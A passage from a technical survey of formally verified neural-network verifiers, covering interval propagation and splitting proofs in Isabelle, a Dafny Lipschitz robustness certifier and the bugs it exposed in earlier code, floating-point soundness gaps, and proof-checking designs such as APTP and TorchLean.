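| | Whole region | x2 in [0, 0.5] | x2 in [0.5, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | [0, 3] | [0, 2.5] | [0.5, 3] |
| z2 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1] |
| f1 | [0, 3] | [0, 2.5] | [0.5, 3] |
| f2 | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] |
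| y | [−3, 2] | [−2.5, 1] | [−3, 1.5] |

Both upper bounds, 1 and 1.5, are below 1.6. The certificate for query B in the previous section split on the sign of z2 and needed weights for the equations in each case. Here the split is on an input, and each case needs only interval arithmetic.

Splitting x1 instead would leave the upper bound at 2, however finely the program divided it, because one part would always contain x1 = 0 and the whole range of x2. In that part, f1 can still reach 0 and f2 can still reach 1.

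With x2 divided into N equal slices, the largest upper bound is 1 + 1/N. On a slice from a to a + 1/N, f2 is at most a + 1/N and f1 is at least a, so y is at most a + 2/N. This bound is largest on the last slice, where a = 1 − 1/N. The true maximum is 1, so the error is 1/N. Brucker and Stell prove a general result of this kind for functions of one variable. It assumes an isotonic interval extension that is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its result is never more than C times as wide as its input. After an interval of width w is divided into N equal parts, the combined result is wider than the true range by at most 2·C·w/N.

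A program needs 1,001 equal slices to prove that y can't reach 1.001, but only 11 parts if it repeatedly halves the inconclusive part instead. Each of the 10 splits leaves one half with an upper bound of exactly 1, so only the half next to x2 = 1 can need another split.

The IBP rules also bound the error for a network with several inputs. An affine layer multiplies the width of each input interval by the absolute value of its weight and adds the results, and ReLU never widens an interval. In the example, a square input box of side s therefore gives bounds on y that are at most 7·s wide. These bounds contain a real output of the network, which is at most 1, so the upper bound is below 1.6 if 7·s is below 0.6. A grid of 12 by 12 boxes meets this condition, so splitting settles query B after at most 144 boxes, although two well-chosen ones suffice.

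The same argument works for any ReLU network and any UNSAT query, because a gap always separates the closed set of reachable outputs from the closed forbidden box. But the number of boxes can be enormous. Halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and 2^784 for a small 28-by-28-pixel image.

### What a verified splitting loop must prove

The two rows of bounds on y prove query B only because every allowed x2 is in [0, 0.5] or in [0.5, 1]. If a bug made the second part start at 0.51, IBP would still give correct bounds for both parts, but the program could miss a counterexample at x2 = 0.505. A verified loop therefore needs a proof that the parts cover the region.

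It also has to terminate, at least in Isabelle. The logic requires every function to have a value for every argument, since an equation such as f(x) = f(x) + 1 would otherwise imply 0 = 1. A developer who defines a recursive function must normally prove that the recursion ends. The easiest way to guarantee this is a step limit that shrinks with every call:

```
verify(limit, X):
    if the IBP bounds for X miss the forbidden box: return UNSAT
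    if limit = 0: return UNKNOWN
    choose an input i and a number m
    let X1 be the part of X where x_i ≤ m
    let X2 be the part of X where x_i ≥ m
    if verify(limit − 1, X1) and verify(limit − 1, X2)
            both return UNSAT: return UNSAT
    otherwise: return UNKNOWN
```

**Loop theorem.** If verify(limit, X) returns UNSAT, then X contains no counterexample.

*Proof.* We use induction on the limit. If the program returned UNSAT in its first line, the claim follows from the network theorem and the box test. This is the only way to get UNSAT with a limit of 0. Otherwise both recursive calls returned UNSAT, so by the induction hypothesis neither X1 nor X2 contains a counterexample. Any x in X satisfies x_i ≤ m or x_i ≥ m, so it belongs to X1 or X2 and isn't a counterexample.

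The proof does not depend on how the program chooses i and m. A developer can use any heuristic, even an unverified one, and replace it later without changing the proof. A bad choice, such as always splitting x1 in the example, only leads to more UNKNOWN answers.

Many verifiers keep a queue of unfinished boxes instead of calling themselves recursively. The proof then uses an invariant, a statement that holds before and after every step. Here, the invariant is that any counterexample in X lies in some box in the queue. Removing a box is safe if IBP has ruled it out, and replacing a box with two halves is safe if the halves cover it. When the queue is empty, X contains no counterexample. A developer could prove that this loop ends on every UNSAT query by formalizing the argument about the gap, but the loop may not end on a SAT query. Suppose the forbidden outputs are [1,5]. The only counterexample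 is the corner x1 = 0, x2 = 1, where y equals 1. A loop that runs the network only at the midpoint of each box never tests that corner, and the upper bound for the box containing it never falls below 1, so without a limit the loop runs forever. Splitting on neuron signs doesn't have this problem, since there are only finitely many combinations of signs.

Brucker and Stell have already proved that equal slices cover the whole interval. Their lemmas show that the first slice starts at the lower end of the interval, the last one ends at the upper end, and each slice begins where the previous one stops. The last condition rules out gaps, such as the one left by dividing [0, 1] into [0, 0.2] and [0.8, 1]. These lemmas assume exact arithmetic, and the same formula can fail with rounding. In double precision, the interval from −10¹⁶ to 1 has a computed width of 10¹⁶, because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds down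 to 10¹⁶. Adding this width to the lower end gives 0, so the last slice ends at 0 and no slice covers the inputs between 0 and 1. The recursive loop avoids the problem because both parts meet at the same number m and keep the original outer bounds.

### From definitions to a running program

The functions `run` and `bounds` are mathematical definitions that Isabelle can translate into a program. According to *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), Isabelle's code generator is a thin rewriting layer that produces PolyML, OCaml, Haskell and Scala. It takes equations that Isabelle has accepted as theorems and reads them from left to right. The two equations for `bounds` become a function with two cases, one for an empty list and one for a list with at least one layer.

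Isabelle's code generator can use any proved equation, so the executable version of a function can differ from the one in the proofs. Isabelle's interval type, for example, contains only pairs whose lower bound does not exceed the upper one, so a program can't declare an arbitrary pair to be an interval. Brucker and Stell define a function that sorts two numbers and makes an interval from them. They prove that it equals a version that builds the interval through a checked constructor, and instruct the generator to use the second version.

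Most real numbers have no finite representation, so by default the generated code represents reals as fractions of integers of unlimited size. For a ReLU network with rational weights, this is enough to compute exactly the bounds that the theorem describes, because IBP only adds, multiplies and compares. For a network with sigmoid neurons, the exponential function usually gives irrational values, which the program would have to replace with rational bounds proved correct.

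However, exact fractions become long. If the inputs and all weights have eight decimal places, the bounds can have 16 after the first affine layer and eight more after each further affine layer, reaching 64 after seven. The extra digits slow down every multiplication in a verifier that runs IBP on thousands of boxes.

### Replacing fractions with rounded numbers

Floating-point numbers have a fixed length and are much faster, but ordinary rounding would break the affine lemma, since a computed upper bound could be slightly below the true one. The usual remedy is outward rounding. As *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* explains, the program rounds down every operation for a lower bound and rounds up every operation for an upper bound.

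The operators ▽ and △ round down and up, so ▽(t) ≤ t ≤ △(t). The proof of the affine lemma now needs this inequality for each addition and multiplication in the affine rule. The ReLU lemma doesn't change, because taking a maximum involves no rounding. Neither does the induction over the layers, which uses only the fact that each step encloses the layer's true values. The new bounds are slightly wider, so the verifier may return "unknown" when the exact bounds lie just outside the forbidden box.

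Hardware numbers also include infinities and NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as 0·∞, and the proof must cover these values. Every comparison with NaN is false, so a verifier that returns UNSAT if the upper bound is less than 1.6 is safe when the bound is NaN. If the condition were instead "unless the upper bound is at least 1.6", the verifier would return UNSAT without justification. A verifier can avoid these values by using a type from Isabelle's library, which represents floating-point numbers with unlimited integers and has operations for rounding up or down. These numbers don't overflow, but they are slower than hardware numbers.

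Even with outward rounding, the theorem is about the network as a function on the real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that interval evaluation with outward rounding always encloses the exact value of this function, but can miss outputs of the deployed network, which also rounds. This can happen because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a neuron might add 10¹⁶, −10¹⁶ and 1. If the verifier adds them in this order, no step needs rounding and it gets the interval [1,1]. If the deployed network adds 10¹⁶ and 1 first, rounding removes the 1 and the result is 0.

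A theorem about the deployed network needs a different definition of `run` that rounds each operation as the hardware does and fixes the order of the additions. If `bounds` adds in the same order, the lemmas still hold, because the result of ordinary rounding always lies between the results of rounding down and rounding up. But the theorem then covers only that order, and software that distributes sums over many processors may change the order between executions.

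### What exists in Isabelle

Brucker and Stell wrote that combining their interval library with existing work on neural networks in Isabelle could lead to a "correct-by-construction" verification tool. The neural network part is a second AFP entry, *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026). It defines feed-forward networks both as directed graphs and as lists of layers, and proves that the two models agree on the networks that both can represent. The layer model has a list-based version, optimised for execution, and a version based on vectors and matrices, which is generally easier to reason about. The entry proves these two versions equivalent, so theorems about the matrix version can carry over to the list version that runs. It can also import networks from TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of the machine learning library TensorFlow. *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks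 for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* describes an earlier prototype, which demonstrated the approach on a network that recognises digits.

Stell's PhD thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning for High-Assurance Systems* (2025), links intervals to networks. It proves in Isabelle that network computations are inclusion isotonic and have the interval extension property, the two conditions for enclosure, and that they are Lipschitz continuous. The network theorem therefore already has, in substance, a machine-checked proof. The thesis offers three ways to verify a network: deriving an exact formula for its output, interval analysis, and interval analysis with subdivision. In July 2025 Stell listed a separate AFP entry on verifying networks as still to be submitted, and in April 2026 the AFP entry on network models still referred readers to the thesis for the verification approach.

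In this framework, a user imports a network into Isabelle and proves properties of it with the system's help. It is not a standalone verified verifier that accepts any supported query, and no published Isabelle development seems to provide one based on IBP. The closest Isabelle talk at LogicNN's *FLOC 2026 Workshop on Logical Methods for Neural Network Analysis* (2026) was on IsaGrad, which verifies automatic differentiation, the method that computes gradients for training. Attala combines Isabelle with Marabou to verify robot software with neural components, with a Segway robot as the case study, so Marabou provides the part of the argument about the network. Verified interval propagation exists in another proof assistant, Lean, in *TorchLean* (2026) and LeanCert's *Verified Neural Network Propagation*.

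The proofs above of the two layer lemmas, the network theorem, the UNSAT test and the loop theorem are therefore pen-and-paper arguments, as are the changes for outward rounding. Isabelle has checked closely related results, but not these exact statements about one complete program. Writing such a program and proving the statements about it in Isabelle looks like a modest project, because the mathematics is elementary and much of what is missing is bookkeeping about list lengths and bounds, which also took up much of the work on the Imandra checker. Making the program fast would be harder, since each replacement of exact fractions or simple lists with something faster needs its own proof.

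## A verified robustness certifier in Dafny

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a complete verified program, though for a narrower task than general queries. The program is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer specifies what each procedure requires and guarantees, and Dafny tries to prove automatically that the code meets the guarantee. When Dafny can't, the programmer adds intermediate facts such as lemmas and loop invariants.

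The program certifies that a classifier's prediction is robust. The allowed inputs are all those within a distance e of a given input, and the forbidden outputs are those in which another class has the highest score. The answer "Certified" corresponds to UNSAT. Any other answer leaves the query undecided, because the program doesn't search for counterexamples.

### The robustness test

A number L is a Lipschitz bound for a function g if |g(v) − g(u)| ≤ L·‖v − u‖ for all inputs v and u, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. This means g never changes by more than L per unit of distance. The program uses such bounds for the gaps between scores. L_ij is a bound for the function N(v)[j] − N(v)[i], where N(v)[i] is the score of class i on input v.

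Suppose class j has the highest score on v. The program certifies v at radius e if, for every other class i,

N(v)[j] − N(v)[i] > e·L_ij.

*Proof that the test is sound.* Let u be any input within distance e of v. Moving from v to u changes the gap between classes j and i by at most e·L_ij. The gap at v is larger than that, so the gap at u is still positive. This holds for every rival i, so class j still has the highest score at u.

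The example network becomes a classifier if its two neurons give two scores, s1 = f1 and s2 = 2·f2. The gap s2 − s1 is then the old output y. On the input x1 = 0, x2 = 1 the scores are 1 and 2, so class 2 leads by 1. The Lipschitz bound for the gap, worked out below, is about 5.15. At radius 0.15 the gap can change by at most 0.77, which is less than the lead, so the test succeeds. At radius 0.2 the bound allows a change of up to 1.03, so the test fails.

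The program adapts a design from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) and works in two stages. The first stage runs once per network. It reads the weights and computes a bound L_ij for every pair of classes. The second stage takes a list of scores, a radius and the table of bounds, and makes one comparison for each rival class. It doesn't need the input or the weights, so the amount of computation per test doesn't depend on the size of the network.

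### Bounding a layer

The operator norm ‖M‖ of a matrix M is the largest factor by which M can lengthen a vector. Since M·v − M·u = M·(v − u), it is also the largest factor by which the layer can increase the distance between two inputs. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it adds nothing. In the last layer, the gap between scores j and i depends only on the difference between rows j and i of the matrix. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap changes by at most the length of that difference times the distance between the layer's inputs. For n layers this gives

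L_ij = ‖M_1‖ · … · ‖M_(n−1)‖ · ‖row j of M_n − row i of M_n‖.

The example's first matrix has rows (2, 1) and (−1, 1) and an operator norm of about 2.303. The score rows are (1, 0) and (0, 2). Their difference has length √5, or about 2.236, and multiplying this by the operator norm gives a bound of about 5.15. Bounding each score separately and adding the results would give 2.303·(1 + 2), or about 6.9, so bounding the gap directly is tighter.

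The Dafny code computes this product in a loop that runs backwards from the last layer. The loop invariant is that the product so far is a valid bound for the part of the network from the current layer onwards. One lemma proves this for the last layer, and another proves that multiplying by the previous layer's norm preserves it.

The norms are harder to compute because there is no direct method. Leino and colleagues used the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by MᵀM until it points in the direction that M stretches most. Every intermediate vector gives a stretching factor that M achieves, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) concludes that such an estimate can't support a robustness guarantee unless the method has converged. The method may also fail to converge to the right value if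 the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch.

Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023). It relies on two facts:

- The norm of MᵀM is the square of the norm of M.
- The operator norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is easy to compute.

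The program replaces M with MᵀM several times, takes the Frobenius norm of the result, and takes one square root for each replacement. The squaring makes the largest stretch dominate, so the bound tightens quickly. For the example's first layer, whose true norm is 2.303:

| Steps | Power method, starting from (1, 0) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 2.646 |
| 1 | 2.295 | 2.360 |
| 2 | 2.302 | 2.306 |

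Gram iteration can stop at any row of this table and still return a safe bound.

Repeated squaring produces very large numbers, so after each step the program divides the matrix by a bound on its Frobenius norm and truncates every entry to 16 decimal places. It measures the truncation error and adds it to the bound. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2. The new guess is never below √x, so this calculation can also stop at any time. All the arithmetic uses exact fractions.

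Dafny proves that the result is at least the operator norm for any number of steps. The proof takes three textbook results as axioms: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts listed above. It doesn't need to show that the bound converges to the true norm, because a loose bound would only make the program certify fewer inputs.

### The theorem

The guarantee of the second stage, with s for the list of scores, is:

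**Theorem.** Suppose Certify(s, e, L) returns true. Let N be any network for which L contains valid gap bounds, and let v be any input with N(v) = s. Then every input u with ‖v − u‖ ≤ e has the same highest-scoring class as v.

The first stage meets the condition on L because Dafny has proved that the stage's results are valid bounds. The other conditions are part of the definition of a network. N must be a list of matrices with ReLU after every layer except the last. Layers can't have bias terms, which rules out most trained networks, although Tobler and colleagues expect this restriction to be easy to remove. N(v) is the exact result over the real numbers.

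Tobler and colleagues compare their design with certifying computation, because the program checks a network's outputs without relying on the training process. But the program is a verified verifier, because it computes its own evidence instead of receiving a certificate from a solver, and the proof covers that computation.

### Faults in the earlier certifier

Leino and colleagues proved their method sound on paper, but their released code could certify answers that weren't robust. Using the power method was a weakness in the design. Tobler and colleagues also found two bugs and a rounding problem.

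One bug was in the power method's rescaling step, which divides the vector by its length to keep the numbers manageable. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length. If a layer consists of the single weight 10⁻⁵, each step multiplies the vector by 10⁻¹⁰. The added constant is then ten times the vector's length, so the vector shrinks when it should return to length 1. The code computed a norm of about 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, below the true value of 10⁻⁵.

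An attacker can create such small weights without changing what the network does. Halving all the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next leaves every output the same, because ReLU(z/2) = ReLU(z)/2. Tobler and colleagues did this repeatedly to an ordinary classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The old certifier reported that the resulting network was both correct and robust at radius 1.58 on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images. Attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Someone could publish a network like this and advertise it as robust, and a buyer who checked it with the old certifier would wrongly confirm the claim.

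The other bug was in how the code handled ties. Before looking for the second-highest score, it excluded every class tied for the highest score instead of only the winning class. If all the scores were equal, no class was left to compare, and the code certified the output at any radius. The example network gives both classes a score of zero at (0, 0), so the code would certify that input, even though the network assigns (0.01, 0) to class 1 and (0, 0.01) to class 2. Tobler and colleagues could use gradient descent to find inputs for which real image classifiers gave all-zero scores.

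The rounding problem also appears in a network with two even smaller weights of about ±1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, close to the limit of 32-bit floating-point numbers. The old code computed Lipschitz bounds of exactly 0 for this network and therefore certified every output at every radius. The Dafny program returns a bound of 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is safe but very loose, since the true value is about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸.

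These are small errors in short pieces of code, and testing on normal networks would probably have missed them. The proof rules them out because each one breaks a stated guarantee, either by making a computed norm smaller than the real one or by making the test accept an output that isn't robust.

### Why the test needs specially trained networks

The test is incomplete, so it can fail even when a label is robust. In the example it failed at radius 0.2, although the nearest input where the two classes tie is 0.243 away. The test used a bound of 5.15 on how fast the gap changes per unit of distance, but the gap never changes faster than √17, or about 4.12. Multiplying norms gives a tight bound only if the direction in which each layer stretches most is also the one to which the next layer is most sensitive. This is rarely true, and the error compounds with every layer. A single bound for the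 whole input space must also cover the steepest part of the function, even if the function is nearly flat around the input being tested.

This makes the test useless for ordinary networks. Leino and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier in the usual way. It classified 99.2% of test images correctly and withstood their attack at radius 0.3 on 96.9%, but the test certified none of the images.

To fix this, they made the test part of training by adding one more class, "not robust", whose score is the highest value of s_i + e·L_ij over all rivals i. This is the highest score any rival could reach, relative to the winner, after the worst change within the radius. The extra class wins whenever the test fails. Since it is never the correct label, normal training penalises the network for every training image it can't certify, and the network learns to keep its bounds small. On CIFAR-10, a set of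 small colour photographs, the resulting bound was 15.8. A search found a slope of 11.0, so the bound was less than one and a half times the true maximum.

Leino and colleagues also prove that using a single global bound does not, in principle, limit which points can be certified. If bounds computed separately around each point can certify a finite set of points for one function, then another function classifies those points the same way and can be certified at all of them with a global bound. The theorem does not establish whether training can find such a function.

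After training, Tobler and colleagues discard the extra class and recompute the bounds with the verified program. Faulty estimates during training can therefore make a network harder to certify, but they can't produce a false certificate. On networks trained this way, the verified program certified nearly as many test images as the old code.

### Rounding in the network

Like the theorem for interval propagation, this one doesn't cover the network as it runs, because a deployed network's scores are rounded and the condition N(v) = s is therefore generally false. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge this gap. One might hope that it is harmless, since the Lipschitz bounds are larger than necessary and the slack could absorb the rounding.

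Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that the verified program's answers can be wrong when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. He found counterexamples for all three of the program's original image classifiers, at tiny radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii people normally use, he looked for counterexamples among pairs of ordinary images with 8-bit pixels and found none.

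Murray then tested what someone who controls the weights could do. He added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. Over the real numbers this changes almost nothing. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the sums lose fine detail that the subtraction can't restore. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, he found another image within the radius that the network labels differently. The same change produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10. These altered networks add constants, so strictly they fall outside the 2025 theorem, but the tiny-radius counterexamples come from networks that fit its definition.

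Larger Lipschitz bounds would not solve the problem, because rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the real-number bound and subtracts the rounding separately. The new test requires

computed gap at v − e·L_ij − (E_v + E_ball) > 0.

The argument goes from floating point to real numbers and back. The exact gap at v is at least the computed gap at v minus E_v. The exact gap at a neighbour u is at most e·L_ij smaller than the exact gap at v. The computed gap at u is at most E_ball smaller than the exact gap at u, and this last bound must hold for every u within the radius.

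Murray bounds these errors layer by layer, assuming the worst possible rounding, with the recurrence D_k = α_k·D_(k−1) + β_k, where D_k bounds the difference between the computed and exact values after layer k. The factor α_k is slightly more than the layer's operator norm, and β_k is the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers in the layer. The program also checks at each layer that no number can overflow. The bound holds whatever order the hardware uses to add up the products in a layer, so summation order does not cause the difficulty here that it causes in interval propagation.

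The new test rejects every false certificate Murray found. It certifies nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii, because their huge intermediate values make the β terms huge too. For normal networks with 32-bit arithmetic, most of the certified MNIST images remain certified, but on CIFAR-10 the certified share falls from 46% to 19%. Running the network a second time in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the actual deviation raises that share to 33%. With 16-bit arithmetic, the test certifies nothing.

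Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, taking standard properties of the operator norm as axioms. A separate Python program of about 2,000 lines runs the test, and it has not been formally verified. He used AI tools to develop both the proofs and the program. This matters little for the proofs, because Rocq checks them and Murray audited the definitions and theorem statements. Confidence in the Python code depends on his review and on tests, in which its real-number part exactly reproduced the Dafny program's outputs.

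The 2025 work has verified code for an idealised network, while the 2026 work has unverified code but a verified theorem about the network as it runs. The theorem assumes standard rounding, even for numbers very close to zero. TensorFlow replaces such numbers with zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and Murray has extended the theory to this case, but so far only with a proof on paper.

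## Systems that combine verified algorithms with certificate checking

The Imandra checker receives a contradiction vector for every leaf of a proof tree, so it only has to multiply and add. The Dafny certifier receives no evidence and computes everything itself. In designs between these two, the solver can supply part of the evidence and leave the checker to compute the rest. Supplying less evidence makes the certificate smaller but leaves more code to prove correct.

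### A scale of hints

| Hint from the solver | Task of the checker | Code that needs a proof | Solver work repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contradiction vector for each leaf | One weighted sum per leaf | The recursion over the tree and the weighted sum | None of the search |
| Slopes for neurons of uncertain sign | One pass of bound propagation per leaf | The bounding rule for every type of layer | One pass out of many |
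| Only the tree of splits | Solving every leaf | A solver for the problems at the leaves | All the work at the leaves |
| Nothing | Finding the whole proof | The verification algorithm, apart from its heuristics | The whole search |

Contradiction vectors make checking easy but take up a lot of space. In Marabou's encoding, each ReLU neuron contributes two equations, so a leaf for an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons, needs about 600 weights. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such proofs as extremely large, which uses up the verifier's memory and slows down the checker. Its best method for removing unnecessary parts shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% on average.

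Slopes are used in linear relaxation, which bounds a neuron by linear functions instead of constants. If z lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) is at most u·(z − l)/(u − l), the line through the endpoints of ReLU's graph on that interval. It is also at least α·z for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In the example network, z2 lies in [−1, 1], so f2 is at most ½·(z2 + 1). Since f1 always equals z1, this gives

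y = 2·f2 − f1 ≤ z2 + 1 − z1 = 1 − 3·x1 ≤ 1.

This settles query B (can y lie in [1.6, 5]?) without a split. Marabou had to split because its linear equations don't include the upper line.

The lower bound on y depends on the slope α. With α = 0, y is at least −2·x1 − x2, which is never below −3. With α = 1, the bound is x2 − 4·x1, which can be as low as −4. A verifier may run many passes to find good slopes, but a checker that receives them needs only one pass. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a bad choice can prevent the checker from confirming a correct answer but can't make it confirm a false one.

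A bare tree for query B would contain only the instruction to split on the sign of z2. The checker would then have to find its own proof that neither case has a solution. Without that instruction, the checker would be a verified verifier, which must also find the split.

### A checker for bare trees

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, built a checker that works from bare trees. They point out that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, Marabou and several other verifiers all search in the same way. Each splits on the signs of neurons and tries to rule out every case, so it can record its tree with little extra effort. In the resulting format, APTP (activation pattern tree proof), a certificate lists the sign choices that lead to each leaf. For query B, the list has two entries:

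```
(assert (or (and (<  N_2 0))
            (and (>= N_2 0))))
```

The checker reads the weights from the network file, so the certificate can leave them out. It first confirms that the tree is well formed, with both branches present at every split. For each leaf it then writes a mixed-integer linear program, a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Every neuron whose sign is still open gets a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

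f ≥ z, f ≥ 0, f ≤ a·u, f ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

The conditions force f = 0 and z ≤ 0 when a = 0, and f = z and z ≥ 0 when a = 1. This reproduces the ReLU exactly, provided l and u are true bounds on z. If the checker wrongly took 0.5 as the upper bound of z2, the conditions would exclude the valid input x1 = 0, x2 = 1, where z2 is 1. A full soundness proof would therefore have to cover the calculation of these bounds as well as the solver.

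The commercial solver Gurobi decides whether each program has a solution, and the checker certifies the answer if none does. Because the encoding is exact, a tree with one leaf and no splits is a valid certificate for any UNSAT query, but the checker then has to solve the whole query. More splits usually make the leaves easier to solve. In Duong and colleagues' experiments, NeuralSAT's trees had 95 leaves on average and left about 600 neurons open per problem, while α,β-CROWN's had 230 leaves and left about 410 open. The researchers suggest that developers could use a verifier's fastest settings during development and switch to settings that produce easily checked proofs at the end.

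The checker can also shorten a proof. After ruling out a leaf, it checks the leaf's parent, and if the parent has no solution either, it skips the parent's other branch.

The checker is about 800 lines of Python, but its results also depend on Gurobi, which is far larger. Duong and colleagues assume that the solver is correct and suggest running several solvers to guard against errors. They give a pen-and-paper proof of the checking algorithm. To check the code, they ran CrossHair, a tool that explores a program's possible paths, on a simplified version of about 100 lines with no optimisations and a stand-in for Gurobi. CrossHair confirmed the required behaviour on 58 paths before it ran out of time. This is some evidence that the code combines the results from the leaves correctly, but it doesn't test the encoding of the network or the solver's output.

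Researchers working on SAT solvers, which decide whether logical formulas can be true, have faced the same choice. Duong and colleagues note that fast but untrusted programs check proofs in the common DRAT format, while slower verified checkers use extended formats such as LRAT. A similar arrangement should be possible for neural networks, though Duong and colleagues do not build one. An untrusted program could solve each leaf of an APTP tree, add splits where neurons are still open, and store a contradiction vector for every final case. A verified checker like the one in Imandra could then confirm the result, so nobody would have to trust Gurobi.

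### TorchLean's shared graph

TorchLean covers several points on the scale in one system. George and colleagues built it in Lean, which, like Imandra, is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Their main concern is that people often train one version of a network and verify another. Each conversion between file formats can change what the network computes, and a checker that starts from the converted version won't detect the change.

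TorchLean compiles a network into a graph that it uses both to run the network and to verify it. Each node of the graph has an operation, such as a linear layer or a ReLU, a list of parent nodes and an output shape. The weights are stored separately. A Lean definition specifies what the graph computes by evaluating each node after its parents. Lean can evaluate the same graph on real numbers, floating-point numbers, intervals or linear functions.

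For networks written in TorchLean with supported operations, a Lean proof shows that the compiled graph computes the same function as the original program, which removes the conversion gap. For networks imported from elsewhere, the guarantee still depends on the import script.

TorchLean can itself run IBP and linear relaxation on the graph. George and colleagues are still working on slope optimisation and branch-and-bound search in Lean. For now, TorchLean can also check files from external verifiers. This is useful because, in a small test, an external program settled about twice as many queries as the best native method.

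TorchLean's *Verification*, a chapter of its manual, distinguishes three levels of assurance:

- *Proved* means that Lean has a theorem about an object defined in Lean.
- *Checked* means that Lean has recomputed an imported result or validated its structure.
- *Assumed* means that the claim rests on something outside Lean, which TorchLean names openly.

### Recomputing a ReLU node

TorchLean reads two kinds of file in connection with α,β-CROWN. The more informative is the node certificate, which describes the bounds at every node of the graph. TorchLean's *CROWNNodeCertAlphaBeta*, the documentation of the checker, lists five fields. For the ReLU layer of the example network they could contain:

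| Field | Meaning | Content for the example |
|---|---|---|
| ctx | Which node is the input, and its size | The input node, size 2 |
| ibp | An interval for every neuron | z1 in [0, 3], z2 in [−1, 1] |
| crown | A lower and an upper linear function of the inputs | f1: both 2·x1 + x2; f2: 0 and 0.5·x2 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5 |
| alpha | The lower slope for each uncertain ReLU | f2: 0 |
| beta | The phase of each ReLU: −1 inactive, 0 uncertain, 1 active | f1: 1; f2: 0 |

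Lean recomputes the functions in the crown field and compares them with the certificate. For f2, it reads the interval of z2 and computes the upper line ½·(z2 + 1). It then replaces z2 with the upper function of z2, x2 − x1, and gets 0.5·x2 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5. The slope 0 gives the lower function 0. Both functions match the certificate, so Lean accepts this part of the node. For f1, the phase is active, so Lean copies the functions of z1.

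The upper function of the output, y = 2·f2 − f1, uses the upper function of f2, whose weight is positive, and the lower function of f1, whose weight is negative. It equals 1 − 3·x1, as before, and its largest value is 1.

The claimed functions must match the recomputed ones within a small tolerance for decimal rounding in the file. If the certificate gave 1.2 − 3·x1 for y, Lean would reject it, even though this is also a true upper bound and would settle query B. Lean does not need the crown field, since it computes the same functions itself, but the field is useful for debugging because a mismatch shows where the external program and Lean disagree. Lean does use the slopes, which save it from searching for good ones.

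### A phase for an input split and for a neuron split

A phase of 1 or −1 lets Lean treat a ReLU exactly, so Lean checks the phase against the interval in the certificate. An active phase requires a lower bound of at least 0, and an inactive phase requires an upper bound of at most 0. For z2 in [−1, 1], Lean rejects both phases.

Splitting the input region can narrow the interval enough for a phase to pass. The manual's example is a network with one input x in [0, 1] and a neuron x − 0.5. Cutting the region at 0.5 leaves the neuron inactive on one side and active on the other. In the two-input example, cutting both inputs at 0.5 gives four boxes:

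| x1 | x2 | Interval of z2 | Phase | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | uncertain | 0.5 |
| [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | active | 1 |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [−1, 0] | inactive | −1 |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | uncertain | −1 |

The sign of z2 changes along the diagonal x1 = x2, so z2 takes both signs in some boxes however finely a program divides the region. The relaxation still gives valid bounds for those boxes.

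A split on the neuron itself is different. The active case of z2 contains every input with x2 ≥ x1, which is a triangle. The allowed inputs still form the same square box, so IBP still gives [−1, 1] for z2, and the phase test fails. **A pure neuron split therefore does not pass the test when the intervals come from IBP on the input box.**

An external program could instead write [0, 1] into the certificate by assuming that z2 is not negative. The phase would then pass, because the acceptance rule compares only the linear functions with Lean's own results. TorchLean's *α/β-CROWN certificate step function (graph dialect)* calls the intervals "trusted-for-this-theorem". But the resulting bounds would hold only for inputs in the active case, and the inactive case would still need to be covered.

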